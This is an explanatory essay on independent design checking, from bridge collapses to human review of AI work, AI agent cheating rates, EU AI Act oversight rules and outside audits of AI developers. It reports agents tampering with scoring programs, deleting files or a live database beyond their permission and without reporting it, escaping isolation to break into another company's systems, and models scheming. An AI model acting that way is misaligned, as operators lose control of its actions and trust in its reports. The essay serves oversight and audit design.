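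A second engineer would probably have caught one of the errors. The designers did not revise the weight they had assumed for the bridge as the design developed. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that the weight rose by 18%. The commission found that this error alone would have condemned the finished bridge. It is less certain that a second engineer would have rejected the chords, because the commission also found that nobody yet knew enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically. Another expert might have shared Cooper's confidence, although Douglas had not.

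The bridge showed some warning signs before it collapsed. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, the bend in one member grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks. Cooper and the contractor at first thought earlier damage had caused the bend, but Cooper's site inspector, Norman McLure, disagreed. Cooper ordered work to stop on the day of the collapse, too late to save anyone. The commission concluded that nothing done after 27 August could have saved the bridge, but that better judgement might have saved the workers. It also criticised the contractor for not having an engineer on site with the experience and authority to take complete control.

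### The Hyatt Regency walkways, 1981

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods instead, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one.

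The change resembles two people hanging from a rope when the lower one lets go and holds the other's ankles instead. The rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, found that the new rods essentially doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections. Even the original connections had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code, but they would have held the load on the night of the collapse.

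The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes several chances to catch the problem:

1. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, expected the fabricator to design the connections. The fabricator took the drawings to mean that the engineers had already done so.
2. A technician in Duncan's firm asked him about the change to two sets of rods. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".
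3. An architect asked whether the new arrangement was safe. Duncan said it was, without making the necessary calculations.
4. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. The engineers reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof steel.

The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed. The technician and the architect noticed the right issue, but they raised it with the man whose work was in question and accepted his answer.

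Duncan's supervisor, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings without making sure that anyone had reviewed the one showing the connections. Missouri revoked both men's licences, and the court upheld the decision. When the engineers' professional society considered the case, the engineer of record argued that each person was responsible for his own part of the work. A committee rejected the argument and recommended expelling him, but the society's board suspended him for three years (ASCE, 2007).

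### The Florida International University bridge, 2018

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge fell onto a busy Miami road, killing a worker and five people in vehicles. The span weighed about 930 tons, according to OSHA's *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019). It failed at the joint between a diagonal member and the deck. Construction Dive reports that the load on this joint was almost double what the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had calculated. FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength.

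Louis Berger, an outside engineering firm, had reviewed and certified the design. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) explains how the review missed the error. Florida required a separate firm to verify unusual bridge designs using different programs and processes from the designer's. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the check and had not included the cost of an outside review in its price. Louis Berger first bid $110,000 for a ten-week review, but two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work in seven weeks for $61,000.

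Its engineer used different software, but he modelled only the finished bridge. He did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction, and the bridge failed at a joint during construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreed budget and time did not allow it. He nevertheless certified that the plans met all the requirements.

Louis Berger wasn't qualified to do the review either. Florida's transport department had rejected its application in 2013 for lack of experience with complex concrete bridges, but the department's website mistakenly listed the firm as approved. FIGG did not ask for the official approval letter, and the department did not check its records when the certificates arrived.

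Cracks at the joint grew much worse in the days before the collapse. FIGG decided to retighten steel rods inside the diagonal member without an independent review of the plan. The NTSB calculated that this added about 1.6 times as much sideways force on the joint as clamping force. The span fell while workers were on the job and traffic was still passing underneath.

The NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even if the builders had roughened a concrete surface there. Equipment World's *NTSB* covers tests by WJE, an engineering firm working for FIGG, which instead blamed the builders for not roughening it. The NTSB judged that the collapse might have been prevented if Florida had explicitly required a qualified reviewer to check every joint, and it recommended adding that rule.

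### Independent checks in Germany and Britain

German states license experienced structural engineers as checking engineers, or *Prüfingenieure*. On larger or riskier buildings, a checking engineer who had no part in the design examines the calculations and drawings, often recalculating the critical parts, and inspects the work on site. Fees follow official scales, so a designer can't bargain down the price of the check the way FIGG did in Florida.

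Independent checking works only if someone enforces it. In January 2006, the roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Bavaria, collapsed and killed 15 people. Investigators found mistakes in the calculations for the roof and no record that a checking engineer had approved them.

Britain introduced graded checks for bridges after several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction around 1970. The collapse at Milford Haven in Wales killed four workers. Under the graded system, more complex structures require a checker who is more independent of the designer.

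| Category | Type of structure | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Minor or simple | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | More complex | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | Complex or unusual | A team from a different organisation |

In category 3, the checkers make their own calculations instead of reading through the designer's.

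Engineers disagree about how much independence between designer and checker is worth paying for. *Qualifications and internal checks versus independent proof of structural design* (2017) describes an intense European debate over how far self-regulation and internal checks can replace an outside checker. Accident records are unlikely to settle the debate, because collapses are rare and countries also differ in their building codes, training and materials.

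### What checks could have caught

The best-known study of this question is Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), which reviewed about 800 cases of structural damage and failure. Walraven (2018) summarises results from their work, though he gives the number of cases as 400. Errors in design, calculation and planning caused 37% of failures, errors in construction 35%, and a combination of the two 18%. Matousek and Schneider judged that about a third of all the cases, and half of those in which people were hurt, could have been avoided without additional checks if the next person in the chain, such as the contractor who received the drawings, had paid normal attention and reacted properly.

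In Australia, Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers studied how often designers make errors and which checks find them. Their research group gave engineers and students small design tasks, such as looking up a value in a table or doing a short calculation, and found error rates of roughly 1% to 2%. Even rates this low add up over the many steps of a design. In *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989), Stewart and Melchers modelled self-checking, detailed checking by another engineer, and a quick overview by a senior engineer, and concluded that self-checking mainly finds small slips. A designer who has misunderstood the problem will usually misunderstand it again while checking.

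Matousek and Schneider's estimate probably overstates what a checker would have noticed, because they knew how each case ended. Investigators know which joint broke and can spend months on it. A checker with two working weeks to examine 500 joints has less than ten minutes for each and doesn't know which one might fail. Many sound structures also have cracks and unusual details, so a checker who objected to all of them would raise many false alarms.

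This objection is weaker in the three cases above, because people raised the right issues before the collapses. Douglas criticised the stresses at Quebec, the technician asked about the rods in Kansas City, and Louis Berger's engineer said he had proposed analysing the joints in Miami.

Collections of failures also leave out every error that a checker caught in time, so they can't show how well checking works overall. A fairer test would be to give engineers the original drawings of both failed and sound structures, without telling them which are which. Researchers could then count how many of the fatal errors the engineers found and how many safe designs they rejected.

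## When a person should review an AI system's work

Checking the design of a bridge costs little compared with a collapse. Most of what AI systems produce, such as a reply to a customer or a change to a few lines of code, would do far less harm if it were wrong, and there is far more of it to check. AI systems do make errors, but a person should review a particular piece of their work only if the review would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. The reviewer must also be able to catch the errors the system makes, and have the time to look and the authority to act.

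### A rule for when review pays

Whether review is worth its cost depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the probability that an item contains an error
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of errors that the reviewer catches in time to correct
- *L*, the average loss from an error that gets through
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one item
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects
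- *D*, the cost of one false alarm, such as delay or repeated work

Review prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L* per item. It costs *c* every time, plus the occasional false alarm on a correct item. Review therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Suppose an AI system settles insurance claims, and each error that gets through costs $5,000. A review costs $8. The reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct settlements, and each false alarm costs $100.

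| | Frequent errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Loss prevented per claim | $30 | $2 |
| Cost of review per claim | About $10 | About $10 |

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The number of errors a review prevents also depends on the reviewer's authority. If managers overrule the reviewer half the time, a reviewer who notices 60% of errors prevents only 30% of them.

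Even when errors are rare, reviewing some of the claims may still be worthwhile. Suppose the second system settles 100,000 claims and makes 100 errors, half of them in the 5% of claims that look riskiest. The error rate in that group is 1%, so the reviewer should catch about 60% of the errors there.

| Policy | Cost of review | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
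| Review every claim | $1 million | $300,000 | $1.3 million |
| Review the riskiest 5% | $50,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |
| Review a random 5% | $50,000 | $490,000 | $540,000 |

The random sample catches only about two errors, too few to justify the review on their own. But it can also reveal a rise in the error rate. If an update raised the rate to 1%, the same sample would turn up about 30 errors, and the insurer would know to review every claim again. The sample also includes claims that looked safe, where errors would go unnoticed if the method for picking risky claims were bad.

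### Large and irreversible losses

At the lower error rate, reviewing every claim saves money when an uncaught error costs more than about $25,000. Even if few errors are that expensive, they can account for most of the expected loss.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users about AI agents that misbehaved. A language model rated 41% of the incidents negligible, 38% minor, 17% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about serious incidents. Suppose a minor incident costs $100, a significant one $5,000 and a severe one $500,000. The average incident would cost about $18,000, and severe incidents would account for about 95% of the total. If an operator could identify the few actions capable of severe harm, a person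 could review only those and still cover the actions responsible for nearly all of the expected loss.

The rule compares averages, so it suits an operator who can absorb any single loss. If one error would bankrupt a company, the company can't count on savings from later items to make up for it, so it should spend more on protection than the rule implies. An operator should also spend more than the rule implies when an error could kill someone.

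Operators are also least certain about the rates of rare errors. After 3,000 clean trials, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If an error could cost $1 million and a reviewer catches 40% of errors, review could be worth up to $400 per action. A cautious operator would then require a person's approval even if the system had never failed.

### How much error rates vary between agents

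The security firm Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

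The last column of the table applies the review rule to these rates, with the same review costs as before and a detection rate of 60%.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Smallest loss per cheat at which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $2,080 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $403 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $205 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $86 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $29 |
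| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $23 |

A company that switches from one agent to another may therefore need a very different review policy. But the measured rates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the smallest loss that justifies review could be from about $210 to $1,400. Reviewers may also catch fewer than 60% of successful cheats, because these look like finished work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

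An agent's error rate also depends on the agents around it. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem, even though the shared record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An operator who tests one agent alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat.

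### Limits on reviewers' time

The rule treats each item separately, but reviewers have limited time. They can review every item at the required depth only if the total time needed is no more than the time they have. Naito uses this constraint to argue for limiting the volume of AI output.

Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day and spend six minutes on each item, so they can review 300 items a day. The AI system produces 300 items a day with an error rate of 1%, and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so an average of 1.2 errors a day get through. A new version then makes half as many errors per item, but the company uses it to produce 900 items a day, and the reviewers can examine only a third of them. Even if they still catch 60% of the errors in that third, an average of 3.6 errors a day get through, three times as many as before.

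Naito uses this to answer people who accept superficial oversight because they believe AI makes fewer errors than humans. He thinks the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in high-stakes fields. His argument is convincing for court filings, where more documents don't necessarily mean more justice. It is less convincing if the extra 600 items are medical scans that patients need, because leaving scans unread also does harm.

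Naito's proposal is for institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as patent offices. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito would estimate the burden of each application from features that a clerk can count, such as pages, claims and citations, and limit the total burden that enters review. Judging applications by their content would either take up the time he wants to save or rely on AI systems that can be wrong. In his simulations, which again rely on assumed growth rates, the limit delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. A hospital or company that controls its own volume of work doesn't need this limit because it can slow the system down.

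Reviewers also need a reason to look carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping a person vigilant can become more expensive as an AI system becomes more reliable. An employer can't easily see how carefully a reviewer looked, so suppose it pays only for caught errors, and a careful review of one claim takes $8 worth of effort. In the first insurance example, a reviewer catches one error in every 167 claims, so each catch must earn about $1,333 to make the effort worthwhile. In the second, a reviewer catches one in every 2,500, so each catch must earn $20,000, four times what the error would have cost. If the employer plants known errors, reviewers catch errors more often, and the reward for each can be smaller.

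### When reviewers lower accuracy

Some people argue for removing human reviewers wherever they make results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A reviewer lowers accuracy whenever

(1 − *p*) × *f* > *p* × *d*

In the first insurance example, the AI system settles 99% of claims correctly. For every 1,000 claims, the reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects about 20 correct settlements. If those rejections stand, accuracy falls to 97.6%. The review still saves about $20 per claim, because a wrong rejection costs $100 and an uncaught error costs $5,000.

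Lower accuracy is a good reason to remove human reviewers only when wrong approvals and wrong rejections do similar harm, as they may in spotting fake hotel reviews. When the harms differ, an operator could keep the reviewer and send disputed items to a specialist, who could correct some of the wrong rejections.

Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways it can reduce harm, from least to most demanding: people can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that they do better together than either would alone. A reviewer who can't achieve the third may still be needed to take over when the system fails.

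### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested what happens when AI replaces some human review. Two radiologists normally examine each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI.

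In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some are cancers that the screening missed.

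| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the difference in interval cancers, which could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure, and it met that standard.

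The increase in the share of cancers detected was statistically significant, but that share rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, but these probably don't explain the whole gain, since detection improved for invasive cancers but not for those that had not spread into surrounding tissue.

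Lund University also reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial is good evidence for dropping the second radiologist when the AI finds a low risk, which resembles the policy of reviewing only the riskiest claims. It can't show what would happen without any radiologist, because at least one examined every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's sorting of mammograms from the effect of its help in reading them.

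### Whether human judgement is indispensable

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason other than cost for involving people. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, they argue that human judgement is a structural requirement for any AI system that serves human purposes. Their argument has four main steps.

1. A monitor that reads only a system's own records must give the same verdict whenever the records are the same.
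2. Two runs can leave identical records even though only one of them served its goal. For example, a reference with an author, title and year looks the same whether or not the paper exists.
3. No such monitor can be right about both runs, and adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. The missing information has to come from outside, such as from a search of the literature.
4. Someone must also decide what counts as success. For a system that serves people, that authority belongs to people or their institutions.

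The first three steps are sound, but they show a need for outside information, which a program can also find by searching the literature. Li and colleagues accept this and would automate routine checks once someone has validated them. The fourth step is true almost by definition, because the argument is limited to systems that serve human purposes. So the argument is a good reason for people to set and revise the goals, but it does not require a person to read each output.

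How many errors reviewers catch depends on what they look up as well as how carefully they read. A report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error became public only after a university researcher alerted the media. Someone who reads such a report without opening the judgment has almost no chance of noticing that the quotation is invented.

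### Oversight that only reassures

Human oversight can do harm if it makes people trust a system they shouldn't. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any proposed oversight works. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

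Green's criticism is strongest where nobody has measured how many errors the reviewers catch, because the operator is then relying on a detection rate that could be close to zero. It doesn't show that oversight always fails. In the Swedish trial, the researchers measured how many cancers went undetected, and the radiologists were clearly useful. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, and an operator can partly meet it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

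The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person, such as a reviewer, who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island.

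Blame of this kind can distort the cost rule. If a company can pass the blame for a $5,000 error to a reviewer, its own loss may be close to zero, and it has little reason to make the system safer or give the reviewer more time, even though the customer still loses $5,000. The rule should therefore count everyone's losses, and the company should remain answerable for them. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada answerable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. Li and colleagues recount that the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

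### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

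- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

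The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly. However, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

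The article doesn't require a person to review every output. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so reviewers can sample outputs and concentrate on dangerous actions. It also sets no minimum detection rate, so a company might comply with reviewers who catch very little. Knowing about automation bias protects reviewers only weakly, since AI errors misled even doctors trained to use AI critically. The rule on biometric matches is more promising because the confirmations must be separate, unlike many of the nurses' double-checks.

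### Designing a system that needs less review

Under the cost rule, the most direct way to make review less necessary is to reduce the loss from an error by making actions easy to undo. Suppose a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, so that a mistaken deletion costs $50 instead of $5,000. With an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 60%, reviewing each deletion would prevent an average of only 30 cents in losses and still cost about $10. The company can let the agent delete files without asking.

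Limited permissions reduce the loss too. The agent that deleted another team's file couldn't have done so if it had been able to delete only its own files. Permissions work best when the agent can't change them. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. Without access to the live database, the agent couldn't have deleted it, even if it ignored an instruction not to make changes.

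Some necessary actions cannot be undone, such as sending a payment abroad or publishing private data. If the possible loss is large, a person should approve the action in advance, after seeing the evidence as well as the agent's summary. Approval requests should be few, because someone who must review 200 a day will have little time for each.

Checks during a long task are also most useful just before irreversible actions. Li and colleagues describe a 100-step task in which each step is 95% reliable and each check repairs 99% of the faults present. With eight checks spread over the task, the chance that at least one leaves a fault behind is at most 3.8%, while with a single check at the end, the chance of a faulty result is at most 1%. The two figures measure different things, since a later check might repair what an earlier one missed, but they show that frequent checks aren't automatically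 better. Checking earlier makes sense if an error could do harm or waste a lot of work before the task is finished.

Logs let people find errors afterwards and work out what to undo. They should come from the systems the agent acts on, such as the file store or the bank, because the agent's own account may be incomplete. Logs can be too long for people to read. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. At one minute per message, a person would need more than 1,100 hours to read them all. Software can flag suspicious entries for people to examine, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same problems as the agents.

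Releasing a new version in stages limits the harm it can do while its error rate is uncertain. Suppose a company handles 100,000 claims a day and an update has raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1%. A full release would cause about 1,000 errors on the first day, with losses of up to $5 million. If the company first used the update for 1% of claims, it would cause about 10 errors that day, with losses of at most $50,000. Reviewing all 1,000 of those claims would cost about $10,000, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have about a one in 400 chance of missing them all. The company can then expand the release and reduce the review to a random sample. These checks won't reveal errors that occur once in a million claims, so actions that could cause the largest losses still need tight permissions or prior approval.

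A stop button is useful only if stopping is safe. An agent that halts halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to another. Designers need to define a safe state for each task, such as a transfer fully completed or reversed. Operators should practise reaching that state, and they need to know who may press the button and whether that person is on duty when the system is running.

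Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing the review among people who can notice different problems. In a hospital, a radiologist can correct one patient's report, a developer can look for a gradual decline across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining after patients complain. The radiologist can't see a slow decline from individual cases, and the developer may notice it too late to help the first patients affected.

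## Outside audits of AI developers

A hospital can check the reports that an AI system writes, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own safety tests found. It has to rely on what the developer publishes, much as shareholders rely on managers' accounts. Some researchers, and now several large developers, want outsiders to check developers' safety claims.

### What an auditor could examine

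| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | Access and evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Will the model help someone make a weapon? | The model itself, including unfinished versions and versions without safeguards |
| The developer's safety practices | Do the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and who responds to an alert? | Internal documents, logs, interviews with staff, and permission to test the safeguards |
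| The developer's public claims | Did the tests produce the results that the company published? | Raw outputs, scoring methods, and records of unpublished tests |

Outsiders have mostly tested how finished models behave, usually shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because staff may use a model inside the company long before the public can, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it would benefit from wider access, but a recent incident supports its argument, because it happened before a test of the finished model could have prevented it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to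 isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

An auditor can need less access to check a public claim than to check a company's practices, but only if the company kept good records. Within hours of launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lowered the hallucination rate it had published for the model. An auditor with the outputs and the scoring rules could have worked out which figure was right.

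### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
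2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates in December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

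The four layers closely resemble how a listed American company controls its accounts. The main difference is that law or stock exchange rules support the financial version.

| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in a company's finances | What supports the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls over financial reporting | Top executives certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones |
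| Internal checking team | Internal audit department | The New York Stock Exchange requires one |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Outside auditor | The firm must register with the PCAOB, follow its standards and accept its inspections |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee | The committee must hire the auditor itself |

The accord is voluntary, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no announced means of enforcing it. Trump called it morally binding, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on internet policy, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Public dates make a broken promise easy to notice, but a company could keep this one by hiring a lenient auditor to examine very little.

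Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case and argues that rules would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

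Both critics have something to gain. Desai's firm sells AI audits, and stricter rules on who may audit would favour established firms. But undercutting is a real danger, as the cut-price review of the Florida footbridge showed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has carried out some of the most detailed outside reviews of a developer. One was of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Anthropic's reasons include that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes anyway. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which isn't independent because the argument is about Claude models.

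In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

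METR's reason for agreeing matters because developers are trying to make their models more capable. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. If the second figure rises to 50% for the next model and nothing else changes, the risk becomes one in 40. The evaluator would then need much better evidence about alignment or safeguards to keep calling the risk low.

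In this light review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they judged the company's argument without collecting their own evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither.

METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts about the risks of AI systems that do research and development. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

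METR had far more access for its November work, but readers could see less of what it found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

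In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

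METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, although readers can't know what it might have written without the ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away.

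### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people, and it would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
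2. Tests suggest that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument with a team of six, each working about a day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind apart from a clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft.

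They challenged the first step because it relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls were enough to cause the harm, without any stealth.

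The CrowdStrike outage is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail, but not how well it would stop deliberate sabotage.

The reviewers considered the tests moderately good evidence that the model did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

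The reviewers had two broader objections. The safety case relied on human oversight without explaining what the overseers did in practice. It also compared AI systems with employees, although AI systems work faster, may all make the same mistake at once, and can produce more than people have time to review. The reviewers added that overseers suffer from automation bias and time pressure, and measured miss rates in human review support this.

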